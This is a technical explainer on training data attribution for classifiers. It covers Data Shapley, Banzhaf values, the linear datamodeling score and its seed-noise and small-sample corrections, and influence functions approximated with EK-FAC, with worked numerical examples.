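A datamodel weight is an average marginal contribution at one subset size. Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed as a fair way to pay people for their data, averages over all sizes instead. Let U(S) be the performance of a model trained on S, usually its accuracy on a test set, though the output on a single query works too. The Shapley value of example i is

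φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [U(S with i) − U(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every subset S of the other n − 1 examples, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S. Each size therefore gets the same total weight. The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [U(S with i) − U(S)]

Suppose a classifier has three possible training points, A, B and C, and A and B are near-duplicates. Its accuracy is 50% with no training data, 60% with A or B alone, 65% with C alone, 62% with A and B, 80% with C and either A or B, and 81% with all three.

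Adding image A to an empty training set gains 10 points. Adding it to one other image gains 2 points if that image is B and 15 if it is C, for an average of 8.5. Adding it to both gains 1 point. The Shapley value of A is the average over the three set sizes, (10 + 8.5 + 1)/3 = 6.5. The same calculation for C gives (15 + 20 + 19)/3 = 18. The Banzhaf value of A is the average of its four gains, (10 + 2 + 15 + 1)/4 = 7.

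| Measure | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 6.5 | 6.5 | 18 | 31 |
| Banzhaf value | 7 | 7 | 18.5 | 32.5 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 1 | 1 | 19 | 21 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the 31 points the data gained in total. Ghorbani and Zou derive their formula from three other conditions: a useless example gets zero, interchangeable examples get equal values, and values add up across test points. The Banzhaf value also meets all three, so they don't single out the Shapley value without the fixed total. The fixed total matters for dividing a payment, but Wang and Jia (2022) point out in *Data Banzhaf* that it matters much less for finding bad data, which requires only a ranking.

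*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Banzhaf values are also the weights of an unpenalized datamodel that includes each example with probability one half. Averaging such weights over all inclusion probabilities from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, which is why the Shapley value still gives near-duplicates a substantial share of the credit.

### Why these values rarely reach large classifiers

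Exact computation requires training a model on every subset of the training set, or 2^50,000 models for CIFAR-10. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orderings of the examples. For each ordering, they add the examples one at a time, retrain after each addition and credit each example with the change in performance. They stop once performance is close to that of a model trained on the full set, and count the remaining contributions as zero. Without this shortcut, one ordering of CIFAR-10 takes 50,000 trainings, or about ten days at 17 seconds each, and gives one noisy measurement per image. Their image experiment used 1,000 pictures of dogs and fish and retrained only the top layer of an existing network.

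Seed noise further increases the computation required. Wang and Jia computed values for CIFAR-10 images in five runs that differed only in their seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.001 for leave-one-out effects, so the rankings were almost unrelated. They prove that, among all averages of marginal contributions that meet the Shapley conditions other than the fixed total, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest errors in U before two clearly different examples can swap ranks. It also takes less computation to estimate, because every model trained on a random subset helps estimate the value of every example. But it still requires training many models, and for a large data set nearly all its weight falls on subsets containing almost exactly half the data.

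### Data Shapley from a single run

Wang and colleagues avoid retraining by using Shapley values to divide the change in the query's loss at each training step among the examples in the batch. They value each subset of the batch by how much the loss would have changed if only that subset had contributed to the step, starting from the parameters the run had actually reached. An example's score is the sum of its Shapley values over all steps.

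For small steps, the change in loss is nearly linear in the gradients, and the Shapley value has a simple form:

score of i at step t = −η · ∇loss(query) · ∇loss(i)

A negative score means that the example helped by lowering the query's loss. A more accurate version adds a term for interactions within the batch, so similar examples in it share credit.

The calculation is fast because ordinary training already produces most of what it needs. In a simple layer, an example's gradient is the product of the layer's input and an error signal. The dot product of two gradients is therefore the dot product of the inputs times the dot product of the error signals, so the program doesn't have to store a separate gradient for each example. The simple version took about as long as normal training, and the version with interactions took about twice as long. The study measured these times on GPT-2, a small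 language model, and did not test image classifiers.

In-Run Data Shapley needs the query before training starts, unless someone saves checkpoints and approximates the scores later. Its formulas assume plain gradient steps, but many networks train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step using past gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) derives a version for Adam and finds that an example's value depends on the optimizer.

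Each training step starts from parameters that the full data set produced, so the sum of an image's scores over steps doesn't correspond to any run on a subset of the data, although Wang and colleagues describe such sums as the loss change from training on only a subset. If an early image helps the network learn a feature that later training builds on, its score includes only the immediate change in loss. If two copies of an image appear in different batches, the first may receive most of their combined score because it lowers the loss before the second is used, even though removing either copy would change little.

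One-run scores divide the progress of a particular training run among its training examples. In the GPT-2 experiment, a model retrained without any of the text scored as harmful reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps, so the scores can identify unhelpful data in bulk. But they don't estimate what the classifier would have predicted had it been trained without a given image, which is the basis of retraining-based Shapley values and datamodels.

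## How can one tell whether attribution scores are right?

Attribution scores predict how a classifier would behave if someone trained it on different data, so the direct way to test them is to do that and compare the results with the predictions. Many papers also show the highest-scoring training images next to the query image, so that readers can judge whether they look related. Park and colleagues consider this a useful first check, but subjective and unreliable.

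Park and colleagues found support for this in one of their experiments, on a language model, where the training texts that looked most relevant were not the ones the model depended on most. Annotations listed the facts that each text stated. They removed the texts that stated certain facts, retrained the model, and measured how much its accuracy fell on questions about those facts. Accuracy fell less than half as much as when they removed the texts with the highest attribution scores.

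### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced together with TRAK, tests attribution scores on random subsets of the training set. The experimenter draws M subsets, each usually containing half of the images, trains R models with different seeds on each subset, and averages their outputs on the query. Adding up the attribution scores of the images in a subset gives the predicted output for that subset. The LDS for the query is the Spearman rank correlation between the M predictions and the M averaged outputs. If there are no ties, this is

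ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (M(M² − 1))

where d is the difference between a subset's predicted rank and its actual rank. Papers report the average over many queries.

Here is a case with five subsets.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Average log-odds | Predicted rank | Actual rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 2.0 | 3.8 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
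| E | 2.3 | 3.5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the LDS is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Even predictions in random order would score at least that high one time in fifteen. Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 subsets and averaged the LDS over 2,000 test images. Those 500 models don't depend on the TDA method, so the same ones can be used to test every method.

The LDS uses every score, including the small and negative ones, but it measures only how well the predictions are ordered. The LDS is 0.8 even though all five predictions in the table are too low by 1.2 to 1.8, and it would still be 0.8 if every score were multiplied by ten. A high LDS therefore doesn't confirm a claim such as "removing these 40 images would lower the log-odds by 2".

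It also tests only additive predictions. Heidari and colleagues point out that quite different relationships between training subset and output can have the same attribution scores. Suppose four images form two pairs, and the output for a subset of two images is 1 if they come from different pairs and 0 if they come from the same pair. Four of the six subsets give 1 and two give 0. The four images play identical roles, so they get identical scores, and the additive prediction is the same for all six subsets. A method that detected the pairing would therefore do no better on this test.

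For the same reason, the choice of model output limits how high any additive method can score. Park and colleagues removed a nonlinear step before the last layer of a language model because it made the outputs level off and so lowered the LDS. Even with a suitable output, the LDS can be low. On ImageNet, datamodels fitted to 30,000 trained models reached only 0.14. A score that low could reflect poor estimates, a relationship that isn't additive, or noise in the retrained models, and the LDS alone can't distinguish between these causes.

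Another limitation is that the LDS usually compares models trained on half of the data, while the classifier in use is normally trained on all of it. Park and colleagues checked this on pictures of cats and dogs, and found that queries with a high LDS on 50% subsets also tended to have a high LDS on 75% subsets.

Papers also differ in how they compute it. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses 100 subsets and 1,000 queries for image classifiers, and *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses 50 subsets. The number of seeds per subset also varies and strongly affects the result.

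### Removing one image, or the top-scored images

Koh and Liang tested their scores by leave-one-out retraining. For a logistic regression on the 55,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST training set, they found that predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. Researchers usually summarize such a test with the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes across training images.

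Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, ran the leave-one-out test on a logistic regression and a three-layer network, both trained on 5,000 images of digits. They retrained each classifier 5,000 times, leaving out a different image each time. All nine methods they compared did better than chance on the logistic regression, but none did well on the network. The test measures how well a method estimates the effect of leaving out one image, and on a neural network, random variation between training runs hides most of these effects. With only one training run per removed image, even perfect scores might have shown almost no correlation with the measured effects.

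Ilyas and colleagues flipped predictions by removing a query's top-scored training images all at once and retraining, which produces effects large enough to measure. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* does this for 100 test images that the classifier originally gets right. A method does well on this test if it puts the most influential images at the top of its list. The test doesn't cover the order of the thousands of images further down, or the images that hurt the prediction.

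Removal tests also take far more computation, because each query and each TDA method needs its own retrained models. Ilyas and colleagues tested 300 CIFAR-10 queries, which took 48,000 trainings for a single method. Beating random removal is weak evidence that the scores are right, since even a crude similarity measure can find some of the images that matter. On one of the tasks in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, scores computed from untrained networks beat the random baseline.

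### Finding mislabelled images

Another test takes less computation because it needs only one training run. The experimenter gives wrong labels to some randomly chosen training images, often 10% of them, trains the classifier, and ranks all the training images by self-influence, which is an image's score for its own prediction. Like Feldman and Zhang's memorization score, self-influence should be high for images with wrong labels. *Integrated Influence* (2025), which uses the test on MNIST and CIFAR-10, adds that randomly mislabelled images share no consistent relation between label and content, so they give each other little support.

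The result is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled image ranks above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

This is a sensible test for someone who wants to clean a data set, but it is a narrow test of attribution in general, because it uses one score per training image, the image's self-influence, and none of the scores for test images. Grad-Cos, for example, compares the gradients of two examples by the cosine of the angle between them. Every gradient has a cosine of 1 with itself, so all images get the same self-influence and the method can't beat guessing on this test. Yet Deng and colleagues found that its LDS was better than chance on both linear and nonlinear models.

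Conversely, a method that only measured how hard each image was to fit could do well at finding wrong labels without identifying which training images affect which queries. Park and colleagues chose the LDS partly because results on tasks like this depend heavily on the task's details.

### How seed noise lowers the LDS

The retrained models are a noisy ground truth, because their outputs also depend on the random seed. Vary and colleagues (November 2026) measured how much this matters and worked out how to correct for it.

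They trained a nine-layer residual network on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, with 40 seeds for each half, making 12,000 training runs, and recorded the log-odds on 2,000 test images. They also trained two language models, BERT on the question-answering data set QNLI and GPT-2 on the WikiText-2 collection of articles, with 400 subsets and 20 seeds each.

Let λ be the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. At the median query, λ was 3.43 on CIFAR-10, 0.19 on QNLI and 0.39 on WikiText-2. Averaging over R seeds divides the seed variance by R. The remaining noise is unrelated to the attribution scores, so it leaves their covariance with the outputs unchanged and only inflates the variance of the outputs. The measured Pearson correlation is therefore

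measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

For the median CIFAR-10 query, this gives the following.

| Seeds per subset | Share of the true correlation that remains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.92 |
| 40 | 0.96 |

If the true correlation is 0.6, an experimenter who trains one model per subset will measure about 0.29, and one who trains five will measure about 0.46. Using more subsets doesn't help, because the number of subsets, M, doesn't appear in the formula. On the two language tasks, five seeds are enough to keep at least 96% of the true correlation.

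The factor depends on the classifier and the query but not on the TDA method, so it should rarely change which method scores best on a given set of retrained models. However, it distorts comparisons between data sets and between papers that used different numbers of seeds. A method might seem to work better on language models than on image classifiers only because fine-tuning a language model is less noisy.

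The formula also helps explain why leave-one-out correlations are so low on neural networks. If effects are additive, the variance of the output across random halves of n images is n/4 times the variance of the single-image effects. With 50,000 images and the median CIFAR-10 noise, λ for leave-one-out retraining would be about 43,000. Perfect scores would then have a correlation of about 0.005 with the results of one run per image, and reaching 0.5 would take about 14,000 runs per image. The real figures will differ, because effects aren't exactly additive and may be smaller or larger near the full data set. Still, a leave-one-out correlation near zero is very little evidence about a method's quality unless the experimenter has dealt with seed noise.

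### Estimating the noise instead of averaging it away

An experimenter who uses plain averaging and has a fixed number of training runs has to choose between more seeds, which reduce the bias, and more subsets, which reduce the random error. Vary and colleagues prove a bound on the error that, even with the best choice, shrinks only with the cube root of the number of runs, so halving the bound takes eight times as many runs.

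To correct for the noise, they compute the variance among the outputs from different seeds for each subset, then average these variances over all subsets to estimate the seed variance. They divide this estimate by R, subtract the result from the variance of the averaged outputs, and use what remains to compute the correlation. Two seeds per subset are enough. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed this correction for measurement error in 1904.

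Suppose the two-seed averages for a query have a variance of 2.7 across subsets, and the seed variance is 3.4. Averaging two seeds halves the seed variance to 1.7, so the estimated variance due to the data is 2.7 − 1.7 = 1.0. If the measured correlation is 0.30, the corrected one is 0.30 × √(2.7/1.0), or about 0.49.

The error of the corrected estimate shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of trainings, so halving it takes four times as many trainings. On CIFAR-10, correcting with two seeds removed much of the bias left by averaging over 20 seeds without correction. The correction also magnifies random error because it multiplies the measured value by an estimated factor. A two-seed estimate from a few subsets is therefore still unreliable.

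Most published scores contain seed noise, and many come from five seeds per subset. To compare with these scores, Vary and colleagues compute the noise-free correlation from two seeds, then lower it by the factor that applies to five seeds. This reproduced the five-seed LDS as accurately as training five models per subset, with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer trainings across the three data sets.

### Too few subsets

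The Spearman correlation has a bias of its own when there are few subsets. Its expected value is

((M − 2)ρ + 3τ) / (M + 1)

where ρ is the true rank correlation and τ is Kendall's tau, the share of subset pairs that the predictions put in the right order minus the share they put in the wrong order. Tau is usually closer to zero than ρ, so the measured LDS is too low on average. For a true LDS of 0.4 and normally distributed data, the shortfall is about 0.06 with five subsets, 0.01 with 32 and 0.004 with 100.

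These may look like small amounts, but averaging over 2,000 queries reduces random error and leaves the bias as it is. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, bias was the larger part of the error. The remedy is a formula that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948:

corrected LDS = ((M + 1) × measured ρ − 3 × measured τ) / (M − 2)

In the five-subset case, the predictions order eight of the ten pairs correctly and two incorrectly, so τ is 0.6. The corrected value is (6 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.6)/3 = 1, even though the predicted order was not perfect. The correction is right on average over many draws of subsets, but it can be far off for any one query.

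For the average over all queries, the corrected LDS with 32 subsets was as accurate as the ordinary LDS with 96. With four subsets, its typical error was 3.2% of the LDS. Vary and colleagues measured these errors against the ordinary LDS on all 300 subsets. They also averaged each output over all 40 seeds, so four subsets required 160 training runs and 32 subsets required 1,280. The gains were similar in further tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST with five seeds per subset.

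### Forecasting a larger attribution ensemble

The attribution scores are noisy too, because a TDA method usually starts from one trained model and may make random choices of its own. Averaging the scores from several runs, called an attribution ensemble, reduces this noise and raises the LDS. One would normally have to compute a larger ensemble to find out how much it would help.

Vary and colleagues forecast the answer from a small ensemble. Let c be the noise variance of a single run's predictions divided by the variance of the noise-free predictions, which they estimate from how much the runs disagree. The correlation for an ensemble of E runs is then approximately the correlation for K runs multiplied by

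√( (1 + c/K) / (1 + c/E) )

If c is 4 and two runs give a correlation of 0.30, twenty runs should give about 0.47. An experimenter can use such estimates to decide whether extra runs are worth the computation, and to compare methods at the same ensemble size without running each in full.

They tested the forecasts on four attribution methods. TRAK approximates the classifier by a linear model, EK-FAC is a fast form of influence functions, and SOURCE and TracIn use checkpoints from the training run. Forecasts from two runs were within 0.008 of the measured LDS on CIFAR-10 and QNLI and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. TRAK with a single model per run was so noisy on CIFAR-10 that it needed five runs for a reliable forecast.

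### What the corrections assume

The noise correction requires independent seeds and a TDA method whose randomness is independent of the randomness in retraining, both of which an experimenter can arrange. The seeds in the WikiText-2 collection aren't fully independent, because every subset uses the same ones. Vary and colleagues removed the part of each seed's effect that is common to all subsets, but some dependence may remain.

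The formulas for seed noise and ensembles apply to the Pearson correlation, while the LDS uses Spearman's. To convert between them, Vary and colleagues make a less secure assumption, that the predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution. On CIFAR-10, the outputs came closer to this as more seeds were averaged. On the language tasks, some departures from normality remained after averaging, and on WikiText-2 they grew. The practical effect seems minor, since the average discrepancy stayed below 0.006 across 220 combinations of data set, method, seeds and ensemble size.

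The correction can also be incomplete for very noisy queries. To stop the estimated data variance from getting too close to zero, Vary and colleagues never let it drop below a quarter of the observed variance. With two seeds, this limit leaves some bias for any query with λ above 6.

All the image experiments used small networks on CIFAR-10 or MNIST. The formulas don't depend on the size of the model, but estimating how much they would save on ImageNet requires knowing λ there. If seed noise is low, as on the language tasks, there is less bias to remove. Even an accurate estimate of the LDS measures only how well additive predictions rank random subsets.

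### Shared retraining banks

Because the retrained models don't depend on the TDA method, one group can train them and others can reuse the results. Vary and colleagues have released their collections of outputs, or retraining banks, along with their code. The CIFAR-10 bank holds 24 million numbers, one for each pair of model and query, and takes up less than 100 MB at four bytes per number. Based on the training times that Park and colleagues report, producing a bank this size takes one A100 graphics processor about 100 hours. To test a new method, a researcher need only compute its scores, add them up for each of the 300 subsets and compare the ranks.

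The *dattri* library, which Deng and colleagues released in 2024, provides the trained models themselves. It also includes code for nine TDA methods and three tests: leave-one-out correlation, the LDS and the detection of mislabelled images. The settings include digits, CIFAR-10, a two-class version of CIFAR-10, and models that generate music and text. Each setting has 100 models trained on random halves of the data. The library uses 50 of them to compute attribution scores and the other 50 to compute the LDS, so no method is tested on the models it used.

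Keeping the two groups apart is good practice, but the LDS in *dattri* is computed from only 50 models in all, apparently with one seed per subset, so seed noise is not averaged out. The image settings use only 5,000 training images, and Deng and colleagues adjusted the methods' settings only enough to avoid numerical failures. On the two-class CIFAR-10 data, TRAK was the only method with a clearly useful LDS, and only when it combined several models. These results are fair evidence about the methods at roughly their default settings, but they don't show how the other methods would do with careful tuning.

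A bank covers only the queries, model output and training recipe that its makers chose. Researchers need the trained models themselves to compute a different output, and they have to train a new bank to study a different network. Anyone who adjusts a method to raise its LDS on a bank should set aside some subsets and queries for the final test.

### When only the final model is available

Many people who want to explain a classifier didn't train it. They have downloaded its parameters and may have the training data, but they don't have the training program or any checkpoints, or they can't afford to run the training again. They therefore can't check attribution scores by retraining.

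*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024; NeurIPS 2025) considers the case where only the finished model is available. The researchers see no way to recover what an image contributed during training, so they argue for measuring how sensitive the model is to the image now instead. They propose continuing training from the final parameters, once on all the data and once without image i, and comparing the results.

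sensitivity to i = average over seeds of (output after further training without i − output after further training on all the data)

The second output has to be subtracted because most networks stop training before they have fully converged, so a few more passes through the data would change the output even if no image were left out. Averaging over seeds removes the effect of the order of the images. In their experiments, Wei and colleagues replaced the second output with the average output over all the runs that left out one image, because this gave less noisy results on some data sets.

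The CIFAR-10 experiment used a nine-layer residual network trained for 50 passes through the data, then for up to 10 more at a tenth of the learning rate. It left out each of 50 training images in turn, with 100 seeds for each, and measured the loss on 100 test images. This took around 400 hours on one graphics processor, though it covered only one training image in a thousand. Most of the benefit of averaging over seeds came from the first 10 or 20.

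Wei and colleagues then compared these measurements with the scores from eight TDA methods that need only the final model. The simplest methods multiply the query's gradient by the training image's gradient. On tabular data, such as census records, their scores agreed well with the measurements at first, but less well as further training continued. Scores from influence functions, which also use the curvature of the loss, agreed more steadily, but never as closely as those of the simplest methods at their best. On CIFAR-10, agreement was much lower for every method. Wei and colleagues describe their results as leaving something to be desired.

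On two small regression tasks, Wei and colleagues also compared the same scores with the results of leave-one-out retraining from scratch and found almost no correlation. A method can therefore match the effects of further training yet fail to predict those of retraining. They take this as a reason to judge such methods by further training. But they also show mathematically that these methods approximate a small amount of further training, so some agreement is to be expected and is not evidence that the scores measure an image's effect on the original training.

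*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) had reached a similar conclusion using a different standard. It found that influence functions on neural networks often match leave-one-out retraining poorly, but match a quantity called the proximal Bregman response function much better. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes this quantity as the result of raising or lowering the loss on one example while penalizing changes in the model's parameters and outputs. This gives developers a well-defined target for checking their approximations. Wei and colleagues object that nobody trains networks this way, and that the target was designed to be close to influence functions. Ordinary further training, by contrast, is something a model's owner might do.

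To support their standard, Wei and colleagues checked whether the measured sensitivities could find mislabelled examples. The AUC was 0.995 on film reviews, 0.76 on credit records and 0.63 on census records. Since the sensitivities were measured directly and not approximated, the low figures suggest that a method can have an AUC well below 1 without its estimates being poor.

The main unsolved problem is how much further training to do. After a few steps, the effect of leaving out one image may be too small to measure, and after many passes, the result describes a new model instead of the original. Sensitivity may also be hard to detect if the model already fits an image almost perfectly, because the image's gradient is then close to zero. Such an image could appear to have no influence on the finished classifier even if it was important early in training.

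## How do influence functions avoid retraining?

Removing one image from a large training set should shift the trained parameters only slightly. Influence functions estimate that shift from the gradients and curvature of the loss at the classifier's existing parameters. Frank Hampel introduced them in 1974 in robust statistics, which studies how strongly a few unusual observations can affect an estimate. Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

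### From a weight to a score

Let each training example have a weight that multiplies its loss, so that training minimizes

L(θ) = Σ wⱼ ℓⱼ(θ)

where every weight is 1 for the full training set. At a minimum, the gradient of L is zero:

Σ wⱼ ∇ℓⱼ(θ) = 0

If the weight of example i changes slightly, the minimum moves, and the same condition has to hold at the new minimum. Differentiating the condition with respect to wᵢ therefore gives

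∇ℓᵢ(θ) + H · dθ/dwᵢ = 0

The first term comes from the change in the weight and the second from the movement of the parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction away from the minimum. Solving for the movement gives

dθ/dwᵢ = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

Multiplying by the gradient of the model output f on the query turns this movement into an attribution score:

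score of i = −∇f(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

Removing the example lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the estimated change in the output is the negative of the score. Koh and Liang average the losses, which gives the same estimate because the factors of n cancel.

The inverse Hessian makes the estimated parameter change small in directions where the training loss curves sharply and large where it is nearly flat. For each query, the program computes H⁻¹∇f once, then takes its dot product with the gradient of every training example. On CIFAR-10, this replaces 50,000 training runs with 50,000 gradients and dot products.

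### A regression with three points

A straight line through the origin has a single parameter, its slope, so you can check the formula by hand. For the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), with half the squared error as the loss, the least-squares slope is Σxy/Σx² = 23/14, or about 1.643. Without the third point it is 5/5 = 1, so removing that point changes the slope by −0.643.

The influence estimate uses the Hessian, which is Σx² = 14. The line predicts 4.929 at x = 3, which is 1.071 too low, so the gradient of the third point's loss is −3 × 1.071 = −3.214. Dividing by 14 gives an estimated change of −0.230, little more than a third of the true change.

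The estimate is too small because the curvature of 14 includes the third point's contribution of 9. Without that point, the curvature is 5, and −3.214/5 gives the exact change, −0.643 to three decimals. A point's leverage is its share of the curvature, here 9/14. Dividing the influence estimate by one minus the leverage, here 5/14, gives the same result, and this correction also works for the other two points.

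| Point removed | Leverage | Influence estimate | Estimate divided by (1 − leverage) | Actual change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/14 | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| (2, 2) | 4/14 | 0.184 | 0.257 | 0.257 |
| (3, 6) | 9/14 | −0.230 | −0.643 | −0.643 |

In a linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. With one parameter and 50,000 examples, the average is 0.00002 and the correction hardly matters. If there are nearly as many parameters as examples, the average is close to 1 and the uncorrected estimates can be far too small.

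### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, turned this correction into an attribution method. They score each example with the Hessian of all the other examples, which amounts to one step of Newton's method towards the minimum without that example. For a group, they add its members' scores. In logistic regression the step is no longer exact, because the curvature changes as the parameters move, but statisticians have known since 1981 that it comes very close. The correction again divides by one minus a leverage, so it takes almost no extra computation.

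Adding the scores still ignores how the removals affect one another. Removing the first two points of the example together raises the slope by 0.357, but the rescaled scores predict a rise of 0.307 and the plain ones 0.230.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on two-class problems, including cats versus dogs and trucks versus cars from CIFAR-10. They converted each image to features with a fixed, pretrained network, fitted a logistic regression to the features, and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. The rescaled predictions were close to the true effects in nearly every case, while the plain ones were usually too small. With 2,048 features and 9,600 images, the average leverage in the CIFAR-10 problems can be as high as 0.21.

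If all examples have about the same leverage, the plain scores are too small by a common factor but still rank the examples correctly, so the error would not lower the LDS. However, when Rubinstein and Hopkins selected groups of images in different ways for a cats-versus-dogs task, the groups needed different correction factors, and the plain scores ranked the groups in the wrong order.

All these experiments used logistic regression, which Rubinstein and Hopkins expect to be a good stand-in for larger models. This may not hold, because Feldman and Zhang found that most memorization happens in the earlier layers, which a classifier built on fixed features leaves out. The method still needs the inverse of the Hessian.

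### Why the Hessian of a deep network is a problem

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. A ResNet-50 has about 25.5 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 650 trillion entries, and storing them at four bytes each would take 2,600 terabytes. The number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width.

Even with unlimited storage, the inverse might not exist or might be useless. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse splits it into components along perpendicular directions (eigenvectors) and divides each component by the curvature in that direction (the eigenvalue). A component of 0.001 becomes 0.0001 if the curvature is 10, but 1,000 if the curvature is one millionth. A network with more parameters than it needs has many nearly flat directions, so a few tiny, badly determined components can dominate the score. If any direction is perfectly flat,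 its curvature is zero and the inverse doesn't exist. And because training usually stops before reaching a minimum, some curvatures are negative, which reverses the sign of their components.

The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive number λ to every eigenvalue. With λ = 0.01, the component that had grown to 1,000 is about 0.1. Damping makes the calculation stable, but the scores depend on the choice of λ.

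### Solving for the product without the matrix

Influence functions use the inverse Hessian only in its product with the query's gradient, which is the vector r that solves (H + λI)r = ∇f. Two widely used algorithms find r without storing H. They work because H times a vector v is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. Software that computes gradients can also compute this rate, in a small multiple of the time a gradient takes.

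The conjugate gradient method solves the equation by searching for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each step multiplies the matrix by one vector, and the method picks its directions so that later steps don't undo the progress of earlier ones. In exact arithmetic it needs at most as many steps as there are parameters, but in practice users stop it much sooner. It works only if every eigenvalue of the matrix is positive, and it normally uses the whole training set at each step.

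LiSSA, the other algorithm, uses small random batches. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) write its basic step as

rⱼ = v + (I − αA) rⱼ₋₁

where A is the damped matrix, v the query's gradient and α a step size small enough to keep the sequence from diverging. The sequence approaches A⁻¹v divided by α. In one dimension, with A = 0.5 and v = α = 1, it runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2, which is 1/0.5.

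Directions with little curvature take much longer to converge. With A = 0.001 the answer is 1,000, but after 1,000 steps the sequence has only reached about 633. Stopping early therefore shrinks the flat directions most, much as extra damping would. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* also points out this bias. Zhu and Cangelosi note that accurate results often take thousands of steps, each at least as slow as computing a gradient. Both algorithms also have to start again for every new query.

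### Gauss-Newton and Fisher substitutes

Another approach replaces the Hessian with a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues. The parameters determine the logits, and the logits determine the loss, so the Hessian is a sum of two parts. One comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the logits, and the other from the curvature of the logits as functions of the parameters. The Gauss-Newton Hessian keeps only the part from the loss:

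G = Σ Jⱼᵀ Bⱼ Jⱼ

Here Jⱼ contains the derivatives of example j's logits with respect to the parameters, and Bⱼ contains the second derivatives of that example's loss with respect to its logits. The usual classification loss is convex in the logits, so G has no negative eigenvalues and adding any positive damping makes it invertible.

Dropping the other part treats the network as linear in its parameters near their trained values. The three-point regression model is exactly linear in its parameters, so its G equals the Hessian. For a network, the dropped part is proportional to the errors in the predicted probabilities, so it is small when the model fits its training data well.

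For the usual classification loss, G also equals the Fisher information matrix. To estimate it, a program draws a label for each training image from the classifier's predicted probabilities and computes the gradient of the loss for that label. It then multiplies every pair of gradient entries and averages each product over the images. This requires only ordinary gradients, but G is as large as the Hessian.

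### EK-FAC step by step

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the Fisher matrix small enough to store. It starts by ignoring interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix for each layer. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its block still has 69 billion entries.

A layer's gradient is the product of its inputs a and its error signals g. Computing a block exactly would require averaging products of four numbers, two inputs and two error signals. The older method K-FAC treats inputs and error signals as independent, so it can average the products of inputs in one matrix, A, and the products of error signals in another, Y. Each matrix is only 512 by 512 and takes up about a megabyte.

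EK-FAC then computes the eigenvectors of A and Y. Pairing each eigenvector of A with each eigenvector of Y gives 262,144 directions, one for every weight in the layer. K-FAC sets the curvature in each direction to the product of the two eigenvalues. EK-FAC instead sets it to the average squared projection of the actual gradients onto that direction.

For example, suppose a layer has one input and one output, and a and g are both 2 for half the examples and both 0 for the rest. The true average of a²g² is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of g², both of which are 2, and gets 4. EK-FAC averages a²g² directly and gets 8.

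To score a query, the program rotates the query's gradient into these directions, divides each component by the measured curvature plus λ, and rotates the result back. It then takes dot products with the training gradients as before. The eigenvectors and curvatures don't depend on the query, so the program fits them once and reuses them for every query.

The remaining errors are structural and don't disappear with more data. EK-FAC leaves out interactions between layers, and it measures the curvature along directions that may not be the true eigenvectors. Zhu and Cangelosi derive an error bound for EK-FAC and conclude that the method is more accurate than LiSSA for large models. But the bound assumes that the directions are the true eigenvectors, so it leaves out one of the main sources of error. EK-FAC also covers only fully connected and convolutional layers.

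Even so, it made influence functions practical for large networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, still uses the damped version.

### The fragility objection

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction there, and that removing an example moves the minimum only slightly. Deep networks usually violate the first two assumptions and may violate the third. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation on language models, still gives these violations as a reason to expect poor results.

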